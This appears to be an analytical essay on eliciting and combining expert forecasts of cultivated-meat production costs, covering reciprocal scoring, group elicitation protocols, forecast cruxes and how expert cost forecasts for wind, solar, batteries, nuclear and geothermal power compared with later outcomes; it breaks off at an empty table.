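Test questions help an analyst choose weights, but they don't give experts a reason to work hard on the 2036 question. Forecasting tournaments usually provide that reason by paying for accuracy once the answer is known. For cultivated meat, the average cost in 2036 may never be entirely clear. The Unjournal would prefer to settle its question by asking an AI model, chosen when the question opens, to estimate that cost from public evidence. If the model's 90% interval is more than $50 wide, the question has no definite answer. The fallbacks are a figure from GFI's annual report or the median of published cost studies.

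Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters without waiting for the outcome to be known. Forecasters work in separate groups, and each earns more the closer their answer is to another group's median. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reciprocal Scoring* that if forecasters expect the other group to be skilled and careful, their best strategy is to research the question and give their honest estimate.

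Forecasters can agree without putting in much effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, or all say 100 million after a quick search, and nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows one of the three always does careful research, the others can win only by doing the same.

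Private information causes a harder problem. In the model that Karger and colleagues use, a forecaster cares both about being right and about being close to the others. If a is the importance of being right and b is the importance of the prize, the best answer is:

f = (a × own estimate of the truth + b × expected average of the others) / (a + b)

If each person has one independent and unbiased piece of evidence, their best guess of the others' average is also their best guess of the truth, so they answer honestly. But suppose an engineer has seen confidential plant accounts that suggest a cost of $50 per kilogram, and expects people who haven't seen them to say $20. If the engineer cares equally about truth and the prize, their best strategy is to answer $35. If the prize matters four times as much as truth, it is to answer $26.

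Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. With ten people, the chance is 35%. If the fact is in confidential accounts, the chance is close to 100% however large the team is. Reciprocal scoring is therefore least suited to the unpublished knowledge that makes experts worth consulting about cultivated meat.

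### Two experiments with reciprocal scoring

In their first study, Karger and colleagues asked members of the public in early June 2021 to forecast ten outcomes for the end of the month, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. After exclusions, 1,284 participants remained, in three groups. In the first group, the researchers promised $100 each to the five people whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcomes. The second group could win the same prizes for being closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. In the third group, the control, the winners were drawn at random.

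The table gives each group's median error on a standardised scale, where a more negative number means a smaller error.

| Group | Error of the median forecast | Error across all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Winners drawn at random | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reward for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Reward for matching actual outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

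Both rewards improved accuracy, and the difference between them was negligible for the median forecast. Across all the percentiles, however, people who tried to match the superforecasters did slightly but significantly worse than those who tried to match the outcomes. The comparison across percentiles is more relevant here because a cost model needs the whole distribution. The forecasts were also for only about four weeks ahead, a horizon at which superforecasters have a proven record that participants could reasonably trust.

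The second study was closer to the intended use. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid and how 13 policies or combinations of policies would change that number. Most of the estimates about policies could never be checked, because the government might not adopt the policies. The teams worked separately, but their rankings of the policies for 2020 were very similar, with a correlation of 0.83.

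The basic forecasts of deaths, which the researchers could check, were much too low. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Similar answers from separate teams don't guarantee that either team is right. The ranking of policies could still be sound if both teams merely underestimated the pandemic as a whole. Later research supports parts of the ranking, but it gives weaker support to stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the most effective single policy.

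In a survey afterwards, 7 of the 19 respondents, who had reputations for accuracy, said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. The difference was modest, about 15% on average.

Shared sources would make the problem worse for cultivated meat. Rethink Priorities based its 2021 forecasting exercise partly on cost studies that, according to The Unjournal, were fairly pessimistic. If its forecasters had earned money by predicting one another's answers, the safest answer would have been close to those studies' estimates. A forecaster who suspected that the amino acid prices were far too high would have had a financial reason not to say so.

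### The question about the experts' combined answer

The Unjournal applies part of this idea in its companion question on Metaculus, which asks forecasters to predict what experts will believe about the cost in 2051. The Unjournal defines the correct answer as "the median of the linearly aggregated beliefs" of its evaluators and experts. The pooling rule has to be part of the question because the choice of rule can change the median by $10 or more, as it did for the workshop answers.

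Forecasters try to match the experts, but unlike in reciprocal scoring, the experts earn nothing for matching anyone, so the question gives them no new reason to be careful. The outcome may also depend on very few people, because The Unjournal's form invited projections for 2051 only as an optional comment.

The companion question could still show whether forecasters trust the experts. Metaculus users' own forecast for 2051 is $15.50 per kilogram. If they predict that the experts' median will be $30, they presumably think the experts are too pessimistic. If they predict $15, they may agree with the experts or may just have read the same studies.

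Metaculus also hosts companion questions whose answers nobody will ever observe directly, such as whether $100,000 helps animals more if it funds cultivated-meat development or corporate campaigns for chickens. Test questions can't replace expert opinion on these questions, because no future measurement will settle how to compare one kind of animal suffering with another.

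## Disagreement: discussing it, merging it or reporting it

Experts may disagree about a cost because they read the question differently, know different facts, have different models of the technology, or are too sure of their estimates. A pooling rule treats these causes alike, but they need different responses. For example, if two experts have priced different products, the analyst should reword the question, because averaging their answers won't fix the mistake.

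Two of the cultivated-meat answers show how far apart informed people can be. PersonABC, the industry respondent who used a pseudonym, gave an 80% interval of $15 to $30 per kilogram for 2036. Stefano Lattanzi, who runs the company Bruno Cell, gave $80 to $200.

### Where the gap could come from

Lattanzi and PersonABC may have read the question differently, with Lattanzi pricing a more elaborate product. In the answers that The Unjournal published, Lattanzi cited scaffolds and said consumers will want differentiated products, whose cells have developed into muscle or fat. PersonABC worked from litres of medium per kilogram of biomass, which suggests plain cells. But The Unjournal's cost model adds only $2 to $15 per kilogram for structure, so this difference could explain at most about a fifth of the $80 gap between their medians.

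In other elicitations, the wording has mattered more. *Methods for Estimating Uncertainty* (2008) is a draft chapter from the US Climate Change Science Program by Granger Morgan, the climate researcher David Keith and others. It found that differences in how experts interpret a question can matter at least as much as the method used to elicit their distributions. Careful pilot tests can remove most of this problem.

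Experts may disagree because they have different information. Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* describes a way to check whether an expert is missing any. A junior colleague who has just reviewed the literature sits in on the interview and mentions any published result that conflicts with an answer. Some experts have forgotten the result and change their answer. More often, they know about it but distrust how the researchers measured it, so the reminder won't change their minds.

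PersonABC and Lattanzi differ by only $3 per kilogram of meat on the cost of basal medium ($6 and $9, respectively), so new supplier quotes for amino acids would do little to narrow the gap between their total cost estimates.

PersonABC and Lattanzi have different models of the technology. PersonABC expects perfusion to dominate, while Lattanzi's productivity figures are for a fed-batch process. Lattanzi's central figure is 3 kilograms of cells per cubic metre of bioreactor per day, or about 1,100 kilograms a year. Humbird's model plant costs roughly $500,000 per cubic metre, so a yearly charge of 15% is about $76,000 per cubic metre. At Lattanzi's productivity, the plant alone would add about $69 per kilogram. With Lattanzi's $14 for medium and growth factors, the total is $83 per kilogram, before labour and scaffolds.

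Elliot Swartz of GFI expects even lower productivity, at 2.25 kilograms per cubic metre per day, yet gave a total of only $25. Medium and growth factors account for $9. Even if labour and power were free, the remaining $16 could pay only for a plant that costs little more than a sixth of Humbird's price per cubic metre. Neither Swartz nor Lattanzi described such a calculation, so this is only a possible source of their disagreement. But Swartz and Claire Bomkamp, also of GFI, both named capital costs as a source of uncertainty, and none of the published answers includes a figure for them.

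Either respondent may be overconfident and have given too narrow an interval. This can happen alongside other causes of disagreement, so evidence that the two really disagree about the technology doesn't rule it out.

### Is the spread a calibration problem?

The Unjournal writes that the gap between Swartz and Lattanzi "isn't a calibration problem". It attributes the gap to different prior beliefs about how soon companies can scale up and how much capital they can get.

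Lattanzi's interval doesn't overlap with Swartz's, which runs from $18 to $40, or with PersonABC's. If Lattanzi and either of the others answered the same question, at most one of their two intervals can contain the true cost. PersonABC gives a 10% chance to a cost above $30, while Lattanzi gives a 90% chance to a cost above $80.

Two experts' 80% intervals can fail to overlap even if neither expert is overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert's 80% interval misses the truth one time in five. But this should happen only about 7% of the time if both experts are well calibrated, make independent errors and give equally wide intervals on the log scale. Seven respondents form 21 pairs, so one or two pairs without overlap would be normal. The published answers contain seven. This agrees with the statistical test described earlier, which found far more spread than the stated intervals allow.

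Different prior beliefs can explain why the medians are far apart, but they don't justify the narrow intervals. Lattanzi can expect plants to stay expensive and still allow that Swartz, who has studied the same technology, may be right. The Unjournal's claim would hold if the respondents had priced very different things, but scaffolds probably cost too little for that. The spread therefore probably reflects both real disagreement and poor calibration.

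### Three ways to run a discussion

Swartz and Lattanzi submitted their answers before the workshop, so they answered without hearing each other's reasons there. Group protocols let experts hear those reasons before the analyst settles on a final distribution.

**Delphi** began at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, as a way to forecast how technology would affect warfare. Experts answer anonymously in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers and reasons after each round. The process ends when the answers agree or stop changing. Anonymity prevents a senior person's reputation from swaying the others. Knol and colleagues list common criticisms of the method, including its sensitivity to ambiguous questions and its search for consensus, but also cite Cooke's view that many of these faults come from using it badly.

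**The Sheffield method** brings the experts together with a facilitator. They first write down their judgements in private, then compare and discuss them. Finally, they agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. Nobody has to change their mind, so Lattanzi could still expect a cost of $100 while accepting that an observer who had also heard PersonABC would take $20 seriously. The experts in effect decide how much weight each judgement gets, so a persuasive speaker can have too much influence.

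In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts research the question and give a first estimate in private. They then see the group's answers without names, discuss why the answers differ, and give a second private estimate. The analyst averages these second estimates, so the experts don't need to agree.

CCSP also describes a more demanding method from the study of earthquake risk. Invited scientists argue for competing models in front of a panel, whose members must represent the views of the scientific community instead of their own. This takes weeks or more of each expert's time. For cultivated meat, the method would let company staff defend their processes without deciding how much weight their arguments deserve.

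### Does discussion improve accuracy or only agreement?

In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments with Delphi. Delphi was more accurate than an average of separate answers in 12 comparisons, less accurate in two and about the same in two. Many of the experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, so they are weak evidence of how well Delphi works with specialists who forecast a cost ten years ahead.

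Seeing other people's estimates is not enough to make a group more accurate. In a 2011 experiment, Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to answer the same factual questions several times. Students who saw the others' estimates gave more similar answers and became more confident, but the group became no more accurate. They saw only numbers, without reasons that could have helped them tell good estimates from bad ones.

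Estimates seem to improve when people discuss their reasons. In a 2018 study by Victoria Hemming and colleagues, 76 people in eight groups used the IDEA protocol to forecast 14 outcomes for the Great Barrier Reef. When checked against the actual outcomes, both individual and group estimates were better after discussion. Discussion also helped to clear up ambiguous wording.

Singh, Sinner and colleagues (2017), in *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks*, studied how discussion affects the width of experts' intervals. They interviewed experts about threats to two bays in New Zealand. Each expert estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much harm threats such as commercial fishing would do to shellfish farming, recreation and other uses of the bays. At a workshop, the experts saw the group's combined results, defended their views to one another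 and then answered again in private. Singh and colleagues had expected one of four outcomes:

| | Best estimates move closer | Best estimates move apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Intervals narrow** | Groupthink | Polarisation into confident camps |
| **Intervals widen** | Better shared understanding, with more doubt | Shaken confidence |

Among the 14 experts who answered both before and after the workshop, best estimates moved closer together and intervals widened. Some of the agreement came from clearer terms. Many experts had first rated the harm from agriculture because it washes sediment into the bays, and afterwards they rated the sediment itself.

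This is a good result for a group that starts out overconfident. If the cultivated-meat respondents reacted the same way, PersonABC's and Lattanzi's intervals might overlap. But Singh and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, and they had no comparison group that answered twice without discussion. They also found that the workshop softened extreme positions, which makes the estimates worse if an extreme position is correct.

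Discussion may narrow intervals when a group has to agree on a single statement. Morgan, in *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*, compares interviews with climate scientists to the conclusions of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The panel's consensus distributions are often narrower than those of individual scientists. Morgan advises the panel to question its authors separately before they start working together.

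Experts can also appear to agree because they use the same words to mean different things. Morgan reports that when senior advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency put numbers on the word "likely", the lowest probability they would accept for it varied by a factor of about 10,000. The Unjournal reports that most workshop participants expect cultivated meat to succeed at scale eventually. That statement includes no probabilities or dates, so the participants may agree on much less than it suggests.

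### The workshop's before-and-after design

The Unjournal's plan for its workshop was closer to IDEA than to Delphi, although it described the elicitation as roughly Delphi when it announced the workshop. According to the *Workshop Agenda* (2026), participants would complete a short form about a week beforehand, discuss the evidence, and answer a live poll on the cost in the last session. Afterwards they would see their original answers and could revise them. The Unjournal regarded both changed and unchanged answers as useful data.

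The Unjournal withheld the distribution of estimates from its summary page to avoid anchoring. This makes sense for first answers, but in a second round it removes the feedback that Delphi and IDEA depend on. Participants would have to revise their estimates without knowing whether they were unusual.

In June 2026, The Unjournal's *Get Involved* (2026) still invited participants to update their beliefs. The Unjournal had no repeat answers, so it couldn't tell whether the workshop had changed anyone's mind. Its summary also gives no result for the live poll.

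Different people gave the public cost estimates before and after the workshop, so the difference between them doesn't show that anyone changed their estimate. The three from the days before the workshop are $25, $50 and $100, and the two from the days after it are $8 and $20. Andrew Stout, who gave the $8 estimate, had not been able to attend live.

### The argument against combining experts

Morgan generally prefers to show the range of expert judgements without combining them, partly because of how analysts choose a panel. They pick experts to cover the main schools of thought, so the panel is not a random sample like the one a pollster uses to estimate how a whole population will vote. CCSP points out that a single outlier may be right while everyone else is wrong.

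Keith (1996) argued in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. If six of seven respondents expected cheap bioreactors, this wouldn't make cheap bioreactors 86% likely, because the organisers could have changed the share by inviting different people.

When experts have very different models of how something works, the combined distribution may represent nobody's judgement. For example, if PersonABC and Lattanzi have equal weight in a linear pool, the median falls between $30 and $80, although each of them sees at most a 10% chance that the cost will be in that range.

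Morgan also warns against feeding combined distributions into a nonlinear model, such as one that multiplies uncertain inputs. Suppose one expert expects medium to cost $0.50 per litre and producers to need 20 litres per kilogram of meat, while another expects $0.20 and 60 litres. Their estimates imply medium costs of $10 and $12 per kilogram of meat. If the analyst pools the prices and the volumes separately and then multiplies random draws, a quarter of the results are $4 and another quarter are $30, costs that neither expert expects. The average result is $14, higher than either expert's figure.

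This last objection applies only to some ways of combining experts. The analyst can run the model separately with each expert's inputs and pool only the final costs, which keeps each expert's assumptions together. A linear pool of a single input also avoids the objection, because each random draw comes from a single expert's distribution.

Morgan and Keith conclude that analysts should usually work out which choice each expert's view leads to. The disagreement matters only if those choices differ, in which case the decision maker learns what the choice depends on. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, gives similar advice because large differences between experts may reflect separate schools of thought.

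For cultivated meat, this approach reveals something that a pooled cost would hide. Five respondents gave both a cost and the probability that $100,000 for cultivated meat would help animals more than the alternatives:

| Median cost per kilogram | Probability that cultivated meat is the better use of $100,000 |
|---|---|
| $1 | 30% |
| $10 | 85% |
| $20 | 15% |
| $50 | 40% |
| $100 | 92% |

Respondents who expected lower costs weren't keener on funding. PersonABC, who answered 15%, explained that $100,000 is too little to make a difference to the industry. Lattanzi, who answered 92%, stressed that large-scale adoption would change a lot. Five answers are too few to establish a pattern, but a more precise cost estimate might not settle the funding question for these people.

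### Why a decision still needs weights

A donor who sees separate distributions still has to act on them. Suppose the donor will fund research only if there is at least a 40% chance that the cost will fall below $25. The lognormal fit to PersonABC's answer gives about 80%, and the fit to Lattanzi's gives almost zero. Funding is justified only if PersonABC's view gets at least half the weight. Whether the donor funds or declines, the decision implies a judgement about that weight, which others can question only if it is written down.

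Morgan has used similar reasoning against scenarios, which are detailed stories about the future that usually come without probabilities. Morgan quotes the climate scientist Stephen Schneider, who warned in 2001 that people who received emissions scenarios without probabilities would have to work out their own implicit ones. Similarly, a donor who receives two expert distributions without weights would have to work out implicit weights.

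A donor could try to avoid weighting the experts by choosing an option that does reasonably well on every expert's view, such as a small grant to test cheaper bioreactors. This is sensible when such an option exists. Otherwise, a rule of avoiding the worst outcome in effect gives most of the weight to whichever expert is most pessimistic about each option.

Cooke (2007) defends combination on other grounds, arguing that experts come to agree through the scientific method itself, so an elicitation shouldn't be expected to produce agreement. The people involved can instead agree on how to combine the judgements before they see the result. If they accept the method, they can't object that the pooled distribution matches nobody's opinion.

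The right weights may also depend on who uses the answers. *Expert Judgment, Meta-analysis, and Participatory Risk Analysis* distinguishes advising on one particular decision from reusing judgements that experts made for another purpose, or for none in particular. Anyone can reuse the workshop's public answers, and The Unjournal can't know how much each future reader will trust company staff. If it published only a pooled distribution, it would impose its own weights on all of them.

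### Publishing both, or splitting the forecast

Analysts can publish both separate and combined results, though Verdolini and colleagues call the choice between them one of the most important in presenting an elicitation. Analysts can show every expert's distribution next to an equal-weight pool and let readers change the weights. Readers who accept Morgan's argument can ignore the pool, and those who need a single distribution can see how it was made.

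Another option is to split the forecast at a crux, an open question whose answer would change the experts' estimates. The Unjournal identified four cruxes at the workshop:

- whether gene-edited cell lines that don't need added growth factors will prove themselves at commercial scale by 2030–2033
- whether hydrolysates can fully or almost fully replace purified amino acids
- what it will take, and how long, for companies to move from contract manufacturers to their own plants
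- whether even the pessimistic published cost analyses are too optimistic about real production

To split a forecast on the cell lines, the analyst asks each expert for the probability p that they succeed, and for one cost distribution if they do and another if they don't. The expert's overall distribution is then:

F(x) = p × F_success(x) + (1 − p) × F_failure(x)

Suppose two engineers agree that the expected cost is $15 per kilogram if the cell lines succeed and $45 if they fail. One puts the chance of success at 80% and the other at 20%, so their overall expected costs are $21 and $39. The analyst can safely combine their cost estimates within each branch and report their disagreement about the probability of success separately. Once the cell lines succeed or fail, the engineers will agree on the expected cost.

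Cancer research has a precedent for this. Morgan describes 1994 work by John Evans and colleagues on the risk from low doses of formaldehyde. They built probability trees on which experts judged how likely each of several biological models was to be correct.

A split helps only if the crux accounts for much of the disagreement, and the cell lines may not. Lattanzi gave an 86% chance that cells making their own growth factors would help cut growth factor costs, compared with 70% from PersonABC, 50% from Swartz and 25% from Bomkamp. If this were the main crux, Lattanzi's cost estimate should have been among the lowest. The three respondents who priced growth factors also put them at only $0, $1 and $5 per kilogram of meat, so removing them would save little. Edited cells might still lower the total in other ways, such as by growing more densely.

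Differing views on hydrolysates don't explain the gap in cost estimates either. Lattanzi gave an 81% chance that most cultivated meat would use them, compared with 50% from PersonABC and 20% from Swartz. Lattanzi was more optimistic than the other two on both technical cruxes, despite giving a much higher cost estimate.

Morgan has used a card-sorting exercise that could help analysts find better cruxes. Each card names a factor that may affect the quantity being estimated. The expert sorts the cards by the strength of that effect, then by how much each factor adds to the uncertainty. Analysts need to be selective, because splitting on all four of the workshop's cruxes would create 16 branches, each with its own cost distribution. They should also avoid conditional questions that are hard to interpret, according to the automatic summary of The Unjournal's evaluation of Rethink Priorities'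 forecasts.

The price of a finished plant per cubic metre of bioreactor looks like a better variable for splitting the question. An analyst could ask PersonABC, Swartz and Lattanzi what the meat would cost if plants cost as much as Humbird assumed, and if they cost a sixth of that. If their intervals still didn't overlap in either case, the analyst would next ask about labour, contamination and which product each of them had in mind.

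## How expert cost forecasts have compared with outcomes

Nobody can check the cultivated-meat answers until 2036, but some older forecasts have reached their target dates. Energy technology costs have mostly fallen faster than experts expected. The main exceptions are large plants that engineers have to adapt to each site, such as nuclear and perhaps geothermal power stations, where experts seem more likely to be too optimistic.

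### Energy forecasts for 2019

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared forecasts from experts and statistical models with the costs observed in 2019. They collected 25 sets of expert estimates from elicitations held between 2007 and 2016, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account of the study by the Italian climate research centre CMCC.

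Only six technologies had both elicited forecasts and observed costs. *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, from CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, lists them as nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two types of electrolyser, a device that splits water into hydrogen and oxygen.

Each of the four statistical models used either Wright's law (the learning curve), in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, or Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. The two give the same forecast as long as production grows at a steady rate. For example, if cost falls 20% per doubling and cumulative production doubles every three years, cost falls about 7% a year.

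Meng and colleagues started the models' forecasts from various past years and compared each method's 90% range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, with observed costs. Way said in CMCC's account that the models' ranges were "much more likely to contain the observed value" than the experts'. The models' medians were also closer to the observed cost for five of the six technologies. Both methods still underestimated progress, with medians higher than the actual 2019 costs for five of the six technologies.

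The models' ranges probably did better partly because they were wider. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk, which follows a trend but also moves up or down by a random amount each year. If s is the standard deviation of those yearly movements, and the analyst estimates the trend from m past changes, the simplest version of the model gives this error variance for a forecast τ years ahead:

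s² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future random movements, and the second from error in the estimated trend, which matters more the further ahead the analyst looks. With yearly movements of about 15%, ten past changes and a ten-year horizon, the 90% range runs from a third of the median to three times the median. Zhuoran Du's answer for cultivated meat, also ten years ahead, implies a narrower 90% range, from about half the median to 1.9 times.

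Meng and colleagues also used both approaches to forecast the 2030 costs of ten energy technologies, and the experts' ranges were again generally narrower. The models gave lower costs than the experts did for more modular technologies, which consist of many identical units, and Meng and colleagues report that the models gave higher costs for less modular ones. Actual costs in 2030 will test whether the experts were too pessimistic about modular technologies and too optimistic about the rest.

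### How much the comparison proves

Six technologies are a small sample, and their costs are related, since two are forms of wind power and two are electrolysers. If each median were equally likely to be too high or too low, and the errors were independent, at least five of the six would be too high about 11% of the time. Correlated errors would make this result more likely.

Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was structural change across the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. Such a change could have lowered most of the costs together, in which case the five medians were too high largely for the same reason.

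Many experts also gave forecasts that depended on a stated research budget, which governments may not have spent. An expert who was right about costs under a small budget should not be judged wrong because governments spent more. But the budgets probably explain little of the error, because experts generally expected higher research spending to lower costs only slightly. Support for building and buying the technologies may have mattered more, and an expert who assumed modest support could have been right about what costs would have been under that support.

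The test may also have favoured the models. The experts gave their forecasts in advance, whereas the researchers generated the models' forecasts after the costs were known. By then, solar costs had clearly followed a fairly steady trend, which made trend models an obvious choice. A Wright's law forecast also requires a figure for future production. If an analyst uses the actual figure, the forecast relies on information that the experts lacked.

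The researchers say the result doesn't show that models are better in all or most cases, and some of the experts' ranges contained the observed cost. For a technology as new as cultivated meat, expert elicitation may be the only method available.

Forecasts for batteries were also too high. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts related to electric trucks. The forecasts vary widely, but together they suggest that battery packs will cost about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Prices had already fallen to that level in 2024. *Clean technology cost projections* describes many published projections as still too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries.

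Ajay Gambhir, who co-wrote the review of forecasting methods discussed earlier, suggested a social reason for this caution when he told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in cost within ten years, even though the cost of solar power has fallen that fast. If he is right, some experts privately expect lower costs than they report. Collecting their answers anonymously might solve this problem, but training them in probability wouldn't.

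### Two surveys of wind experts

In 2015 and again in 2020, researchers led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California surveyed wind experts about future costs. The experts gave a median forecast, a low-cost case with a 10% chance that costs would be lower, and a high-cost case with a 10% chance that they would be higher.

By 2019–20, both onshore and offshore wind cost less than the low-cost case from 2015. In *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions*, Wiser, Rand and Seel (2021) write that almost all forecasts from around 2015 were wrong. Over the previous five years, the cost of onshore wind power had fallen by 35–46% with each doubling of capacity, two to four times the long-term rate. Possible reasons for the faster decline include competitive auctions, larger turbines, low interest rates and low materials prices.

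Even when experts are well calibrated, one outcome in ten should fall below their 10th percentile. Changes in onshore and offshore wind costs also share many causes, so the two misses are not independent. The surveys are strong evidence that the experts missed a sudden change, but weaker evidence of how often they miss such changes.

In the 2020 survey, 140 experts forecast the falls in cost below, compared with 2019. Each range covers onshore wind, offshore wind with turbines fixed to the seabed, and floating offshore wind.

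| Case | Fall by 2035 | Fall by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost (10% chance of lower costs) | 38–53% | 54–64% |
| Median | 17–35% | 37–49% |

In the high-cost case, costs fall more slowly or rise at first. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) compares these answers with the earlier survey and finds that expected costs had halved in five years. This was partly because the experts started from the lower costs of 2019 and partly because they expected further improvements. For onshore wind, their forecasts were close to the long-term learning rate, so they did not assume that the rapid fall of the late 2010s would continue.

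This caution now looks sensible, because one possible cause of that fall has since reversed. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) finds that the yearly charge for repaying investors fell in most countries from the 1990s to 2020, but that interest rates have risen sharply since 2022.

The return that investors require can have a large effect on the cost of electricity. Suppose a wind farm costs $1,440 per kilowatt to build, the average across countries in 2022. It produces 2.1 megawatt-hours per kilowatt each year, lasts 25 years and costs 3% of its purchase price a year to run. If investors require a return of 5%, the electricity costs about $69 per megawatt-hour. If they require 8%, it costs about $85. The cost of building the wind farm would have to fall by 18% to offset the difference, which is about the same as the fall predicted in the more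 cautious of the median forecasts for 2035.

### When past trends stop being a guide

Baumgärtner and Farmer also found that wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, but a wind farm's other investment costs, including installation and permits, have not fallen. A plausible reason is that larger turbines produce cheaper electricity but are harder to install.

As turbines get cheaper, the other costs make up more of the total, so the total falls more slowly. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast a global average of $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and an eventual floor of about $35, in 2020 dollars. A model that fits one trend to the total would not predict this floor. Costs vary about tenfold between countries, and onshore wind in the United States already averaged $35 in 2019, so some countries could go well below the floor for the global average.

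Solar power has shown no such floor so far, because module costs and other investment costs have both fallen by about 12% a year. If these trends continue, solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. But Baumgärtner and Farmer point out that at current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so growth has to slow. Wright's law then gives a cost of $12 to $15 in 2050, because slower growth means fewer doublings. Moore's law and Wright's law fit past solar costs about equally well, so it isn't yet clear which will be right.

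The battery forecast has a similar problem. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* finds that prices fall 28% with each doubling of cumulative production, that production grows 60% a year, and that together these trends imply a price of $27 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. But going from $100 to $27 takes only about four doublings, which would happen by about 2030 at 60% growth. The 2050 figure makes sense only if growth slows sharply, so the forecast depends on a judgement about how soon that will happen, even though it seems to come entirely from data.

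Analysts also have to decide which past production counts as experience. Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, show how much this matters for the two types of electrolyser in Meng and colleagues' study. By 2024, companies had installed about 22.6 gigawatts of the older alkaline type but only 1.1 gigawatts of the newer type, which uses a membrane. If the cost of the core component falls 20% with each doubling of experience, halving that cost for the newer type, from $600 to $300 per kilowatt, takes about 3.1 doublings.

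If the newer type learns only from its own production, those doublings require about 9 gigawatts of new capacity and $3 billion of investment. If both types share one learning curve, the doublings start from a total of about 24 gigawatts and require $60 billion. Atouife and Jenkins consider both assumptions defensible, because the two types use different materials and supply chains but may still share some knowledge. The learning rate is the same in both cases, so a more precise estimate of it wouldn't show which assumption is right.

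### Nuclear and geothermal power

Forecasts can also be far too optimistic. For several decades, cost forecasts for American nuclear power were too low by roughly a factor of three, according to *How predictable is technological progress?*. Lowering these forecasts on the assumption that experts expect too little progress would have made them worse.

Geothermal power, which uses heat from underground, may become another example. In 2024 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, used expert elicitation to project that geothermal costs could fall by up to 80% by 2035. Gambhir thought experts would be embarrassed to make this kind of forecast. The 80% figure is a best case, so a smaller fall wouldn't by itself prove the experts wrong.

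Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt (2026), in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, listed all 514 geothermal plants that started operating over seven decades and found cost data for 206. The global experience rate was −20%, meaning cost per watt rose about 20% with each doubling of capacity. Many early plants cost about $3 per watt, and several recent ones cost more than $10.

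The 90% interval for the experience rate is −41% to −3%. Adjusting for exchange rates changes the estimate to −14% and widens the interval, which includes zero in some versions of the analysis. The data therefore don't rule out flat costs, but they show no sign of a rapid global fall.

Mueller and colleagues interviewed 51 experts to find out why costs rose. Developers had used the hottest and most accessible sites first, so later plants needed deeper or more complicated wells. Underground conditions and regulations also differ from place to place, so designs are hard to repeat. Local drilling crews hold much of the necessary knowledge, and they may need two years to work well together.

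These obstacles vary between countries. The experience rate was −53% in New Zealand and −36% in Indonesia, where newer projects had worse sites. In the United States it was +18%, though Mueller and colleagues are only about 70% confident that the true rate there is above zero. American developers could build on large, fairly uniform sites and hire people from the oil and gas industry.

However, all these figures come from plants that rely on natural underground water and cracks in the rock. Recent hopes are mostly for two new designs: enhanced systems, which use fracking to create the cracks, and closed-loop systems, which circulate a fluid through sealed wells. Both could work in more places, so developers would not run out of good sites as quickly.

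The result again depends heavily on the starting point. At the American learning rate of 18%, an 80% fall in cost takes about eight doublings of capacity, to 276 times the initial level. Growth on that scale by 2035 is implausible if the new designs share experience with all existing geothermal plants. If they start afresh from, say, 50 megawatts, they would need to reach about 14 gigawatts. That is less implausible, but still about 70 times the 0.2 gigawatts of geothermal capacity added worldwide in 2024.

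Mueller and colleagues doubt the IEA's projection but don't rule out large falls in cost in favourable places. They consider their American results consistent with another study's forecast that enhanced systems there will become 50–75% cheaper by 2050. They therefore disagree with the IEA mainly about how fast costs will fall and whether the improvements will spread worldwide.

### Asking experts for ratings instead of costs

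Mueller and colleagues assessed the new geothermal designs with a method that uses experts but doesn't ask them to forecast costs. In *Considering technology characteristics to project future costs of direct air capture* (2024), Sievert and colleagues developed this method for technologies with no cost history. The analyst splits the technology into components, and experts rate how complex each one is and how much companies must customise it for each site or user. The analyst then finds mature technologies with similar ratings and uses their experience rates for the new components.

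The method relies on a pattern in past data. Solar panels are simple and standardised, and their costs have fallen quickly, while nuclear plants are complex and often customised, and their costs have risen in many countries. An expert who can't predict the price of a machine in 2050 may still be able to judge whether a factory could make thousands of identical copies of it.

Humbird's fed-batch estimate for cultivated meat can illustrate the calculation. Suppose the ratings suggest experience rates of 20% for the ingredients (amino acids and growth factors), 5% for the plant and zero for other costs. These rates are invented.

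| Doublings | Ingredients | Plant | Other | Total per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
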